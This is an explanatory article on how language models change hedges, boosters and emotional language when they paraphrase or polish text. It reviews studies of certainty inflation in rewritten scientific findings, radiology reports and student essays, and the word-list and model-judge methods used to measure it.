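# How language models change hedging, certainty and emotion in writing

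## How certainty and emotion are marked in text and measured

People often use large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, to rewrite an email, an essay or a medical note more clearly. More than a billion people use these models every week, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), and a good part of their requests are for help with writing.

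When language models rewrite text, they often change how certain it sounds, and sometimes how much emotion it shows, even though a rewrite is supposed to keep the meaning. For example, a model may change "The drug may reduce pain" to "The drug reduces pain", which reads more smoothly but makes a stronger claim. A rough summary is that models hedge less and express less emotion than human writers. Experiments support parts of this summary and contradict others, and some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count hedges and emotional language.

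### Words that mark certainty and feeling

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "perhaps" or "suggests". *A Survey of Hierarchy Identification in Social Networks* (2018) traces the term to a 1973 paper by the linguist George Lakoff. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, a study of how models rewrite scientific and medical sentences, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) also count verbs like "appear", which stop short of asserting what follows, and source attributions like "according to". *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) includes hedges from casual speech, such as "or something" and even the ending of "circley", used for a thing that is only roughly a circle.

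A source attribution names someone else as the origin of a claim, as in "The doctor wants you to rest." *You might think about slightly revising the title* (2023), a study of teenagers tutoring each other, calls this an attribution shield because the speaker can pass on a claim without saying whether they agree with it.

Writers hedge for reasons including accuracy, protection from blame and politeness. A radiologist who sees a shadow with three possible causes should write "may reflect pneumonia", because the image alone does not show which one is present. The same hedge keeps the report defensible if the patient turns out to have something else. A tutor who tells a pupil "You are kind of wrong" is hedging to soften a correction.

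*From Delays to Densities* (2024) reviews earlier experiments in which hedges made an argument seem less sound and its author less credible, and readers were more easily persuaded without them. But readers rated descriptions of medical research as more trustworthy when they contained hedges. A model that deletes hedges may therefore make a text both more persuasive and less accurate.

A booster is a word that strengthens commitment to a claim, such as "clearly", "must" or "undoubtedly". Some words can be classed as either boosters or hedges. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists "clearly" as a booster, while Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You should probably read this*, give it as an example of a "weasel word" that can signal a hedge. Both classifications are reasonable, because writers do use "clearly" when their evidence is thin. A rewrite can also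 delete "perhaps" from one sentence and "undoubtedly" from the next, so a text with fewer hedges does not necessarily sound surer. Rewriting a claim so that it sounds surer than it did in the source is called certainty inflation, and the reverse is called certainty deflation.

The main difficulty with emotion words is that a word can be associated with an emotion without naming it. *Practical and Ethical Considerations* (Mohammad, 2020), a guide to emotion word lists by a researcher who has built several, gives the example of "failure", which most people connect with sadness although, unlike "dejected", it does not mean sad. Emotion counts will be much higher if they include associated words than if they include only words that name feelings.

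### Certainty, confidence, position and sentiment

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim, whether or not the claim is true. It can differ from actual confidence, which is how sure the writer or model is.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured the certainty a response expresses separately from the model's confidence. They call expressed certainty "decisiveness" and define it as the probability a reader would assign to a claim based on the response alone. To measure confidence, they asked the model the same question twenty more times and took the share of new answers that did not contradict the original one. If five of the twenty contradict the claim that Barack Obama was born in 1961, confidence is 0.75, and an unhedged "He was born in 1961" expresses more certainty than that. Under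 an ordinary prompt, the GPT and Gemini models of the time answered without hedging even when their repeated answers conflicted.

When a model rewrites a text, the confidence that matters is the human author's, which the model can infer only from the author's words. If the author wrote "may", a faithful paraphrase must express the same uncertainty, even if the claim is true.

Position is whether a text argues for something, against it or neither. Sentiment is how positive or negative the text is overall, on a scale with neutral in the middle. "Neutral" therefore has two meanings, and neither of them is the same as "uncertain". Some invented sentences about school uniforms show how freely these properties combine:

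| Sentence | Expressed certainty | Position | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniforms certainly have both costs and benefits. | High | Neutral | Neutral |
| Schools should perhaps require uniforms. | Low | For | Neutral |
| Uniforms may be a dreadful mistake. | Low | Against | Negative |
| Uniforms are undoubtedly a joy. | High | For | Positive |

Actual confidence has no column because readers can't determine it from the text. Abdulhai and colleagues measured position and emotion separately, using a model to classify essays as for, against or neutral and another tool to count emotion words. An essay can therefore move towards a neutral conclusion while using more emotion words.

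### Counting words from a list

The oldest and cheapest method is to count. A researcher takes a list of words, finds every match in a text and divides by the length. For emotion words the result is the emotion-word density:

density = (matched words ÷ total words) × 100

This work relies mainly on two word lists. One belongs to Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that reports the share of words in categories such as tentative, certain and affective. *Two is better than one* (Czarnek and Stillwell, 2022) describes the 2015 version, which has nearly 6,400 entries in 90 categories, including 1,393 for affect. Small panels of judges chose the entries. Some entries are stems, so "happi*" matches "happiness" and "happier", but "happy" needs its own entry.

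The NRC Emotion Lexicon, from the National Research Council of Canada, links about 14,000 English words to eight emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust) and to positive or negative sentiment. Mohammad and Turney paid online workers to rate the words, as they describe in *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon* (2013). They asked which emotions people associate with a word rather than which ones it evokes, because workers agreed much less often about the latter. They also warned that a sentence's emotion is not simply the sum of its words' emotions.

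Emotion-word density, the number of emotion words per 100 words, depends on a text's length as well as its emotional content. A 40-word paragraph with 2 emotion words has a density of 2 ÷ 40 × 100 = 5. If a model trims the paragraph to 25 words and keeps both emotion words, the density rises to 2 ÷ 25 × 100 = 8, even though the model added no emotion words. If the model instead stretches the original to 75 words and adds a third emotion word, the density falls to 4. The same arithmetic applies to hedges. Since models often shorten or lengthen what they edit, a study is easier to trust if it reports raw counts alongside densities.

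Lists also match the wrong words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* uses twelve hedge entries, including "may", and matches whole words. A program that ignores capitalization when applying such a list will find two hedges in "In May the clinic may close". If a rewrite then changes "In May" to "Last spring", the program records a lost hedge. The entry "appear*" is meant for "appears to", but it also matches "appearance". Another rule drops any match with "not" in the three words before it, which is sensible for "not clearly" but wrongly drops "perhaps" in "She is not well, perhaps". The list also omits "suggests", so changing "suggests" to "shows" would leave the count unchanged.

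Emotion lists have the same problem with words about public affairs. Czarnek and Stillwell found "president" and "police" among the positive words of the NRC lexicon, "government" among the negative ones and "vote" in both groups. The sentence "The president told the police that the government would vote in June" expresses no emotion, yet four of its twelve words match, for a density of 33 per 100 words. The problem can affect opinion essays too, because the lexicon lists "arguments" under anger and "advice" under trust, according to the category descriptions in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025).

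Part of the cause is how the lexicon was built. Workers rated about 25,000 word senses separately, but the published list gives each word the emotions of all its senses combined, according to *Sentiment Analysis* (2020). "Console" therefore counts as sadness even when it means a small table. Zad, Jimenez and Finlayson (2021) collected this and many other examples in *Hell Hath No Fury?*, and they guess that the lack of part-of-speech labels causes problems for about a third of the words with an emotion label. In another of their examples, the lexicon marks "kind" as joy and trust and has no separate entry for "kind" meaning "sort". A model that edits "kind of wrong" to "wrong" removes only a hedge, but a count based on this lexicon would also show a drop in joy and trust words.

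Such errors can reverse a conclusion. Czarnek and Stillwell ran both lists, LIWC and the NRC lexicon, over nearly 5 million tweets by 3,573 people aged 18 to 78. Both lists showed positive language rising until about age 50. After that, it fell sharply according to LIWC but kept rising until 65 according to the NRC lexicon. Older people tweeted more about politics, and the NRC lexicon scored political words as positive. When the researchers removed those words, the two curves for positive language looked similar.

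LIWC also has weaknesses. In *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, Hunter and Grant checked its coding by hand on posts from eight users. Depending on the category, as few as 49.6% of the program's matches were correct, and it found as few as 41.7% of the words it should have found. The sample was small, but these are poor scores for such a widely used tool.

Word lists are still useful despite these problems. Mohammad advises researchers to check the most frequent matches by hand and remove the unsuitable ones, to compare texts with each other instead of interpreting a single figure, and to use large amounts of text. He also asks them to word their findings modestly, for example by reporting that anger words rose by 20% rather than that anger rose by 20%.

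### Classifiers and side-by-side judgments

To train a classifier, people label sentences, for instance as certain or uncertain, and a program learns which features go with each label. Katerenchuk and Levitan trained theirs on words together with their parts of speech, which separates "May" the month from "may" the verb. Widmann and Wich compared approaches to measuring emotion in political text and favour classifiers built on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, because these take context into account, which word lists cannot do.

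Most classifiers score one text at a time, but the changes that matter in a rewrite are small. Belem and colleagues tested certainty classifiers built on BERT, an older language model, with texts whose certainty they had raised or lowered. The classifiers gave almost every text a high score, so the scores barely distinguished moderately certain sentences from very certain ones.

Putting the two versions side by side avoids that problem. Belem and colleagues showed people 240 pairs of texts, each an original and a model's rewrite, unlabeled and in random order. The readers rated on a five-point scale which text sounded more certain. Of the 138 people recruited, 129 passed the quality checks. Agreement between readers was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People judge certainty differently, so an average over many readers is much more informative than one reader's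 rating.

Hiring that many readers is expensive, so researchers now often use a model to make the comparison. Belem and colleagues used gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and ran every pair twice with the order swapped. They counted a pair as a tie if the two answers contradicted each other. To check the method, they compared each human reader with the average of the other readers, and the model with the average of all the human readers. The rank correlation was 0.34 for the typical person and 0.47 for the model. They then used the model to estimate certainty distortion, the share of rewrites that sound more or less sure than their source.

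The model is therefore a fair stand-in for an average reader on that task, but this does not show that models judge tone well in general. Chang (2026), in *Institutional Floors and Partisan Lenses*, had GPT-4o-mini label social media posts about political violence one at a time and checked 100 English posts by hand. The model and the human chose the same emotion for only half of them. On moral judgments, the human more often chose "unclear", while the model more readily chose "condemn". A model that favors definite answers is not well suited to measuring certainty, and Belem and colleagues say that other uses of their method need separate validation.

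### Rewrites and separate texts

Studies of models and writing use two designs. In rewriting, a model edits a human text. In writing from scratch, a model does the same task as humans, and researchers compare the results.

Comparing a text with a model's rewrite of it gives stronger evidence about what the model does to certainty and emotion than comparing separate human and model texts. The topic, facts and author stay the same, so the original shows how sure the author chose to sound. Many counting errors also cancel, because a miscounted word such as "president" adds to both scores if it appears in both versions. With separate texts, a difference in what people wrote about can look like a difference in how they felt, as it did in the age study. For example, a human might answer an essay question with a story about a grandmother, while a model surveys the economics.

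Any revision changes some words, so a study of model rewrites needs a baseline. Abdulhai and colleagues found a good one in 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The students had revised their own drafts after comments from an expert. The researchers gave three models the same drafts and comments, then compared each model's edits with the student's own.

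Rewriting experiments cannot show how a model writes from scratch, though. That still requires comparing separate texts, and the comparison is more convincing when there are many texts, with matched tasks and similar lengths.

### From base model to assistant

Researchers can also keep the task fixed and compare versions of a model from different points in its training. Training first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text, using a vast collection of human writing. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, as a web page might. Post-training turns it into an assistant, in stages that developers combine and repeat in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the kind of answer they want. In preference optimisation, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more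 likely. Some methods learn from these choices directly, while others first use them to train a reward model, which scores new answers. In reinforcement learning, the assistant produces answers, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Each stage can change the assistant's tone unintentionally. If the example answers rarely hedge, or if a reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, the assistant will learn to sound certain.

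## Scientific findings and radiology reports: paraphrases that sound surer than the source

Scientists and doctors choose hedges to match their evidence, so a rewrite that drops one can change what a reader believes or does. Belem and colleagues tested models on scientific findings and radiology reports between March and May 2026. One sentence, from a chest X-ray report, describes extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and gives chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one of several possible explanations. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, kept both the finding and the disease in its paraphrase but attributed the space to COPD. A doctor who relied on that paraphrase might start treating COPD before checking for other causes.

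### From pairs of sentences to a distortion rate

To count such changes, the researchers start from an idealised score. Let c(x) be how certain a text x sounds, from 0 to 1. For an original text and a model's rewrite of it, the certainty difference is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

The certainty distortion rate is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. It is the sum of an upward rate, the share with a positive δ (certainty inflation), and a downward rate, the share with a negative δ (deflation).

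Suppose that 30 of 100 rewrites sound surer than their sources, 20 sound less sure and 50 sound the same. The distortion rate is 50%, and the ratio of inflation to deflation is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5. A model that handles hedges carelessly could have a high distortion rate and still have a ratio near 1. A ratio well above 1 means that the model makes claims sound surer much more often than it makes them sound less sure.

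The researchers can't measure c(x) directly, so they estimate δ by having gpt-5.4-mini, the model judge described earlier, compare the two versions in both orders. Each time, the judge reasons step by step about the certainty cues in each text, then picks one of five labels, ranging from one version being "clearly" surer to the other being "clearly" surer. If the two labels agree on direction but differ in strength, the researchers keep the weaker one.

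Human readers often disagreed about which of two texts sounded surer, so the judge's verdict on one pair is weak evidence. A percentage over several hundred pairs is much stronger evidence, as long as the judge's errors aren't all in the same direction.

A controlled test gives some idea of how often the judge makes those mistakes. The researchers had two large models edit scientific sentences to sound surer, less sure or equally sure, then ran the judge on 100 pairs of each kind. The judge detected 99 of the decreases and 91 of the increases. Among the pairs that should have been equal, it reported an increase in 9 and a decrease in 4. This test used a simpler prompt with three options, so the error rates may differ in the main experiment. Still, the results suggest that the judge's errors could account for most of a distortion rate of around 10%, but not most of a 75% rate.

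Some of the judge's individual verdicts look wrong. One radiologist wrote that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and a model changed this to say that it is difficult to determine whether there is fluid. The judge called the rewrite clearly surer, although both versions leave the question open.

### Five models and four tasks

The 397 scientific findings come from SPICED, a dataset that matches findings in research papers with news reports of them. They are single sentences, 29 words long on average, from fields such as biology, psychology and computer science. The 800 medical sentences come from chest X-ray reports written at a Boston hospital. Most sentences in such reports are plain statements like "The right lung is clear", so the researchers sampled 400 that an older classifier scored as certain and 400 that it scored as uncertain.

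Each model performed two tasks on each set. It paraphrased the scientific findings, and it rewrote them as a *New York Times* journalist would. It also paraphrased the radiology sentences, and it put them into simpler language for patients. The prompts were short, like those of ordinary users. The table gives the distortion rates, in percent:

| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | Radiology: paraphrase | Radiology: patient language |
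|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

All five models changed the certainty of more than a third of the scientific findings when paraphrasing them, and did so even more often when rewriting them as news. The rates for radiology reports were much lower. Belem and colleagues suggest this is because models have been trained on many general claims like those in scientific papers and may fall back on familiar phrasings, but have no prior information about a particular patient.

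A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that the prompts differed. The prompt for scientific paraphrases, unlike the one for radiology paraphrases, told models to avoid copying phrases from the source, which almost forces them to replace "may". The patient-language prompt told models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, and four of the five models had their lowest rate on that task. These differences make it safer to compare models on the same task than to compare science with medicine.

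Most of the changes are also slight. If only the label "clearly" counts as distortion, the rates for news rewriting fall from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. One model changed "may be more important" to "can matter more", which the judge scored as an increase in certainty, but many readers would not notice it. Other changes are obvious, such as when Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote a conclusion that vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat to say that they "significantly reduced" it.

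### Which way the changes go

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The exceptions on scientific findings were gpt-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B, with ratios of increases to decreases of 0.9 and 1.0. On radiology sentences, Llama was the only one of the five models that clearly lowered certainty more often than it raised it, with a ratio of 0.6. On the stricter count, four of the five models still made more clear increases than clear decreases in news rewriting.

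A news style can make findings sound more certain. One paper said that its studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can be used to trigger regeneration in amputation wounds. gpt-5.4-nano kept those words, but Claude, Gemini and Qwen wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" it. Like "according to", this phrase names a source, but it raises certainty instead of lowering it, because people can only discover what is true. Another paper reported that the water-repelling quality of a cell channel's pore is "correlated with" how the channel activates. Gemini turned this correlation into a cause by writing that the quality "directly dictates" how the channel opens and closes.

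One model can also make a sentence sound surer while another makes it sound less sure. A paper on ovarian cancer said its results "point to the remarkable efficacy" of a drug delivery system. Gemini called the system "highly effective", while Claude wrote that it "shows promise", which is weaker than the original. The paper also said the results "suggest the value" of testing drugs on tumors grown in chicken eggs. gpt-5.4-nano kept "suggest" and added "may".

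In the controlled test, the judge reported 9 false increases and 4 false decreases, too few to tell whether its own bias explains the upward lean. Belem and colleagues repeated the measurement with a BERT classifier trained on data from *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024), for which experts had labelled 1,600 findings and reports of them. The classifier found less distortion, between 27% and 42% in news rewriting, but again most models inflated more than they deflated.

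This agreement is more convincing because the classifier found inflated certainty even though its errors should hide it. On the controlled pairs, it detected decreases in certainty but barely registered increases.

### Uncertain sources and certain ones

Paraphrases could sound surer on average simply because most sources are hedged, if that is the case. A sentence full of hedges can hardly become less certain, so careless rewriting will tend to make it more certain. To check this, the researchers ranked the sources by how certain they sound. They had the judge compare each source with many others, then fitted a statistical model that gives each sentence a strength score, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins, losses and draws.

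The scientific findings ranked most certain are direct measurements, such as a report that eating walnuts significantly changed the expression of 456 genes in a tumor. Those ranked least certain are interpretations, such as a suggestion that farming "may" help opossums spread. The researchers compared the least certain quarter with the most certain. If models only pulled sentences towards the middle, they would make the uncertain ones more certain about as often as they made the certain ones less so.

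On scientific findings, every model except Llama raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the uncertain sources but lowered the certainty of only 10% to 35% of the certain ones. On radiology sentences, these models raised 25% to 30% of the uncertain sources and lowered under 16% of the certain ones. Only Llama's changes look like a pull towards the middle, or beyond it, because it lowered certain texts at least as often as it raised uncertain ones.

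Claude and Gemini also raised the certainty of about 20% of the scientific findings that were already among the most certain. A team wrote "We show" that a single meal had a lasting effect, and Gemini changed "show" to "proves". That sentence had no hedge to delete, so a count of lost hedges would have missed the change. Belem and colleagues report that *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) found that hedges capture only part of how certain a text sounds.

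### Larger models, and an important exception

The five models in the main experiment are mostly small and cheap. Belem and colleagues also tested larger or newer ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on news rewriting for science and paraphrasing for radiology. They reported how often each model changed the certainty of a finding and how often it raised it, and the downward rates here are the difference between the two. In news rewriting, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed the certainty of 75.3% of the findings, raising it in 48.6% and lowering it in 26.7%, or about 1.8 increases for every decrease. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, raising 15.1% and lowering 31.0%, or about 0.5 increases for every decrease.

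| Model | News: surer (%) | News: less sure (%) | News: ratio | Radiology: surer (%) | Radiology: less sure (%) | Radiology: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 1.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 0.6 | 9.8 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 0.5 | 16.2 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 2.0 | 19.9 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 0.7 |
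| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 1.3 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 1.8 | 14.8 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 15.5 | 3.1 | 5.0 |

Whether a paraphrase sounds surer than its source depends on the combination of model and task. When GPT-5.4 rewrote scientific findings as news, it weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them, but when it paraphrased radiology sentences, it strengthened them almost six times as often as it weakened them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the reverse, strengthening claims in news and weakening them in radiology. A general statement about language models, or even about one model, will therefore be wrong for some of these combinations.

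Because gpt-5.4-mini judged its own rewrites and those of closely related models, a bias toward its own wording could affect the OpenAI rows. But the BERT classifier also showed that gpt-5.4-mini lowered certainty in news more often than it raised it (16.4% against 10.8%).

Larger models did not consistently distort less. From the smallest Claude model to the largest, total distortion fell from 74.8% to 55.7% in news rewriting but barely changed in radiology paraphrases. Larger OpenAI models did no better than smaller ones on news. Gemini 3.5 Flash distorted fewer findings than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only because it lowered certainty less often, so a larger share of its remaining changes raised certainty. The larger Claude and Gemini models are also newer versions than the smaller ones, so the effect of size cannot be separated from that of newer training.

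### Repeated paraphrases and the most likely words

People often pass a text through a model more than once. To see whether the changes add up, the researchers had each of the five original models paraphrase its own output until it had made five versions, then compared each version with the source.

Most of the distortion in scientific findings came with the first paraphrase, and the rates then levelled off, but the share of radiology sentences made to sound surer kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Across the models, this share grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first and fifth paraphrases. The share of sentences made less certain barely changed, and it stayed below 15% for every model except Llama. Random changes in both directions would not produce this pattern.

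In one chain of paraphrases, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Each change is small, and the first might pass as a fair paraphrase. Radiology sentences may be more prone to this because they have more hedges to lose, with 4.84 uncertainty markers per 100 words against 1.54 in the scientific findings. The two sets also differ in other ways, and Belem and colleagues offer the count only as a possible explanation.

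They also asked whether inflation comes from chance in how models choose words. A model gives every possible next word a probability. In the main experiments, the software drew at random from the most likely words, as chat products commonly do. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word, so it should have reduced the unfaithful wordings if they were unlucky draws. Instead, distortion of scientific findings rose by 9% to 20%, depending on the model. Most of the additional changes were increases in certainty, so the surer wording is often the one the model gives the highest probability.

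### Shorter sentences, prior beliefs and learned styles

Hedges add words, so a model may drop them just to shorten a sentence. Belem and colleagues tested this with a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound surer, but news rewriting still raised certainty after they accounted for length, similarity in meaning and differences between models.

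They also looked separately at rewrites whose length differed from the source by at most one word. In news rewriting, several models still raised the certainty of about 45% to 55% of these. Shortening is therefore only one cause of inflated certainty, since a model can replace "suggests" with "shows" without changing the word count.

Models' agreement with a claim does not explain much of the distortion, at least if models can report their own views accurately. The researchers asked the models about each scientific claim, combined each model's position and certainty into a single score for how far it supported the claim, and compared the scores with the changes in the rewrites. If models strengthened the claims they agreed with, the correlation would be positive, but it was about −0.1, which is close to zero and slightly negative.

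Learned writing styles remain a possible explanation. Science journalism often uses confident language, while radiologists have fixed conventions for grading their doubt. A model trained on a lot of both may apply the style of the genre regardless of how much certainty the source expressed. This fits the high rates in news rewriting, but the study didn't test it or another possible cause, training on human preferences.

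### Human-written science news

People distort certainty as well. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies reporting that around 30% of scientific findings are exaggerated in the media. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* compared papers with reports of them on certainty, the strength of causal claims, generality and sensationalism. It found changes even where the overall content matched well, and more in tweets than in science news.

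By contrast, a large study announced by the University of Michigan's information school (UMSI, 2022) found that journalists tend to temper scientific claims rather than exaggerate them. The two results are compatible, since journalists could exaggerate some findings and soften a larger number, as GPT-5.4 did in its news rewrites.

SPICED includes sentences that people wrote about the same findings, so Belem and colleagues ran their judge on those too. The judge detected a change in certainty in 23.9% of the human-written news sentences, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the news rewrites, depending on which of the five models wrote them.

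This comparison is suggestive but not controlled. The journalists were not told to turn one finding into one sentence. They had more context and their own editorial aims, and could put a caveat in the next sentence. The data selection probably also favors them, because the researchers kept only findings whose news version human raters had scored as a close match in content. A sentence that badly overstated a finding may have failed that test, and nobody filtered the models' rewrites this way. A fair test would give journalists and models the same findings and instructions.

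### Whole abstracts and reports

Because most people paste in more than one sentence, Belem and colleagues repeated the experiment on 500 abstracts of papers published in 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and on the full findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. Models paraphrased the abstracts or summarised them in one sentence, and paraphrased the reports or explained them to patients. Since a model can drop or merge claims in a longer text, the judge had to match each claim in the rewrite with its source before comparing the two.

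The models changed the certainty of a smaller share of claims than they did with single sentences, 15.0% to 24.8% in the abstracts and 2.0% to 5.0% in the reports. But the changes to the abstracts were much more skewed towards certainty, with roughly 3 to 12 times as many increases as decreases. Even Llama 3.3 70B, which raised and lowered certainty about equally often in single scientific findings, raised it in 12.3% of the claims in the abstracts and lowered it in about 3.5%.

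The rates for radiology reports are low partly because a findings section has about six sentences, most of them plain observations, whereas half of the single sentences in the main experiment were chosen because they sounded uncertain. The evidence here is also weaker, because the researchers tested the medical version of this judge on sentences they had altered themselves, without independent human ratings, and did no such test for the abstracts.

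### Asking the model to keep the certainty

To test whether a model preserves what a user tells it to, the researchers added three instructions to the scientific prompts, one after another. They told the model first to preserve the meaning of the text, then not to hallucinate (add unsupported content), and finally to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text."

The first two instructions reduced distortion, but rewrites still tended to sound surer than the source. Only the third roughly balanced increases and decreases in certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. In paraphrases, the share of rewrites that sounded surer fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while the share that sounded less sure fell only from 23.9% to 20.7%.

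The instruction is worth adding because it takes almost no effort and removes most of the bias. But about 40% of the rewrites still differed from their source in certainty. Some of these differences are probably noise in the judge's ratings, and many will be slight. A user rewriting a medical report or legal opinion would still need to compare the hedges in the two versions manually.

### Research papers polished by a model

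Scientists more often ask a model to polish their prose than to turn it into news. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, studied polishing in their own field, natural language processing. They had GPT-3.5-turbo improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, mostly from the introductions, with ten prompts that colleagues and students said they used, such as "Please polish the following text". They also compared about 20,000 papers from 2020 to 2022 with about 17,500 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024, after ChatGPT came into use.

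Miletić and Falk computed about 1,000 features of each passage, narrowed them to 24, and tested which ones distinguish the polished passages from the originals. They did not measure certainty directly. Polished passages had longer words, less varied vocabulary, more negations and more adverbial clauses (clauses that begin with words like "although", "because" or "if"). The researchers interpret the negations and adverbial clauses as a preference for more elaborate or qualified sentences, which seems to be the opposite of bare, confident prose.

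Sentence structure is a poor guide to certainty, though. "Although earlier work failed, our method succeeds" contains an adverbial clause but expresses no doubt. Word frequencies are a more direct guide, and they changed in mixed ways. In the polished passages, "possible" fell from 351 to 159 uses per million words and "usually" from 237 to 33, which looks like a loss of hedging. "Demonstrate" rose from 351 to 954, but it partly replaced "show", which is about as strong. "Very" fell from 231 to 58, so some emphasis was lost too.

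Some changes in wording also suggest added caution. The phrase "it has been shown that" became rarer in the polished passages, while "it has been observed that", which commits the writer to less, became more common. In the published papers, "may be attributed to" was almost four times as frequent after ChatGPT's release as before, although it remained rare. The counts of single words cover only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so they leave out "may" and "could", the most common hedges. Together, these figures can't establish whether polishing made the papers sound surer. GPT-3.5-turbo is also several generations older than the models that Belem and colleagues tested.

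Miletić and Falk also tested how readers perceive the polished text. Twenty researchers in the field each compared 20 pairs of passages without being told which version was the original, and two of them rated each of the 200 pairs. They found the polished versions clearer (effect size 0.38) and more exciting (0.26). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The study used the pairs whose versions differed most, so lighter edits may affect readers less.

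Readers also rated the polished text as slightly more authentic (effect size 0.12). The difference in trustworthiness was even smaller and could have been due to chance. Readers disagreed most on these two qualities, with some clearly preferring the human originals and others the polished versions. In interviews afterwards, five of the readers were generally negative about writing by language models, even though the group's ratings had favored it.

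## Student essays: hedges and boosters after polishing, and in essays by ChatGPT

Students also ask models to polish their writing, especially when English is not their first language. In *The Cost of Perfect English*, Liu and Zhu (2026) had four models polish 106 essays and counted both hedges and boosters.

### Four models polish the same essays

University students in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan with upper-intermediate English wrote the essays, arguing about either part-time jobs for students or a smoking ban. Each model polished all 106 essays, and a program counted hedges, boosters, rhetorical questions and pronouns that can address the reader, such as "we" and "you". The table gives averages per 1,000 words, with standard deviations (a measure of how widely the essays vary around the average) in brackets. The ratio is the hedge average divided by the booster average.

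| Version | Hedges | Boosters | Ratio | Questions | Reader pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' originals | 7.97 (8.62) | 9.26 (7.26) | 0.86 | 1.11 (2.44) | 17.16 (22.86) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.68 (7.09) | 8.59 (7.08) | 1.01 | 0.83 (2.24) | 2.72 (6.61) |
| GPT-4o | 7.88 (5.83) | 7.21 (5.12) | 1.09 | 0.63 (1.56) | 1.92 (5.58) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 3.98 (3.75) | 4.91 (4.31) | 0.81 | 0.17 (0.65) | 4.55 (3.16) |
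| Qwen-2.5-Max | 6.50 (6.35) | 7.36 (6.80) | 0.88 | 0.72 (1.96) | 3.77 (8.10) |

All four models used fewer boosters than the students, but their use of hedges varied. Gemini used half as many as the students, while DeepSeek used slightly more.

Gemini cut hedges, but it also removed almost half of the boosters, so the ratio of hedges to boosters barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.81. Counting hedges alone would suggest that it inflated certainty, as models often did when they paraphrased scientific findings. GPT-4o kept the hedges and cut boosters by about a fifth, which raised the ratio to 1.09. By this measure, GPT-4o's rewrites sound a little less sure than the originals, even though they contain fewer hedges and boosters in total.

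The ratio is a crude measure, because a plain statement with no markers can sound very sure. Suppose a student writes "Smoking certainly harms smokers and may harm everyone else", and a model shortens this to "Smoking harms everyone". The rewrite has one less booster and one less hedge, but it makes a stronger claim about everyone else. To detect such changes, researchers would need to compare the two versions side by side, which Liu and Zhu did for only a few excerpts.

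### Large changes and small ones

The students varied widely in how often they hedged. The standard deviation for hedges is larger than the average, so some essays had many hedges and others few or none. In a 250-word essay, one hedge adds 4 to the rate per 1,000 words, so DeepSeek's increase of 0.71 amounts to about one extra hedge in every six essays of that length.

At 0.08 standard deviations, that increase is tiny compared with the spread among the originals. Gemini's cuts are much larger, at 0.46 standard deviations for hedges and 0.60 for boosters. The cuts in reader pronouns range from 0.55 to 0.67.

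Liu and Zhu report no significance tests. The natural choice would be a paired test, which compares each rewrite with its own original. It divides the average change by its standard error:

standard error = √((s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂) ÷ n)

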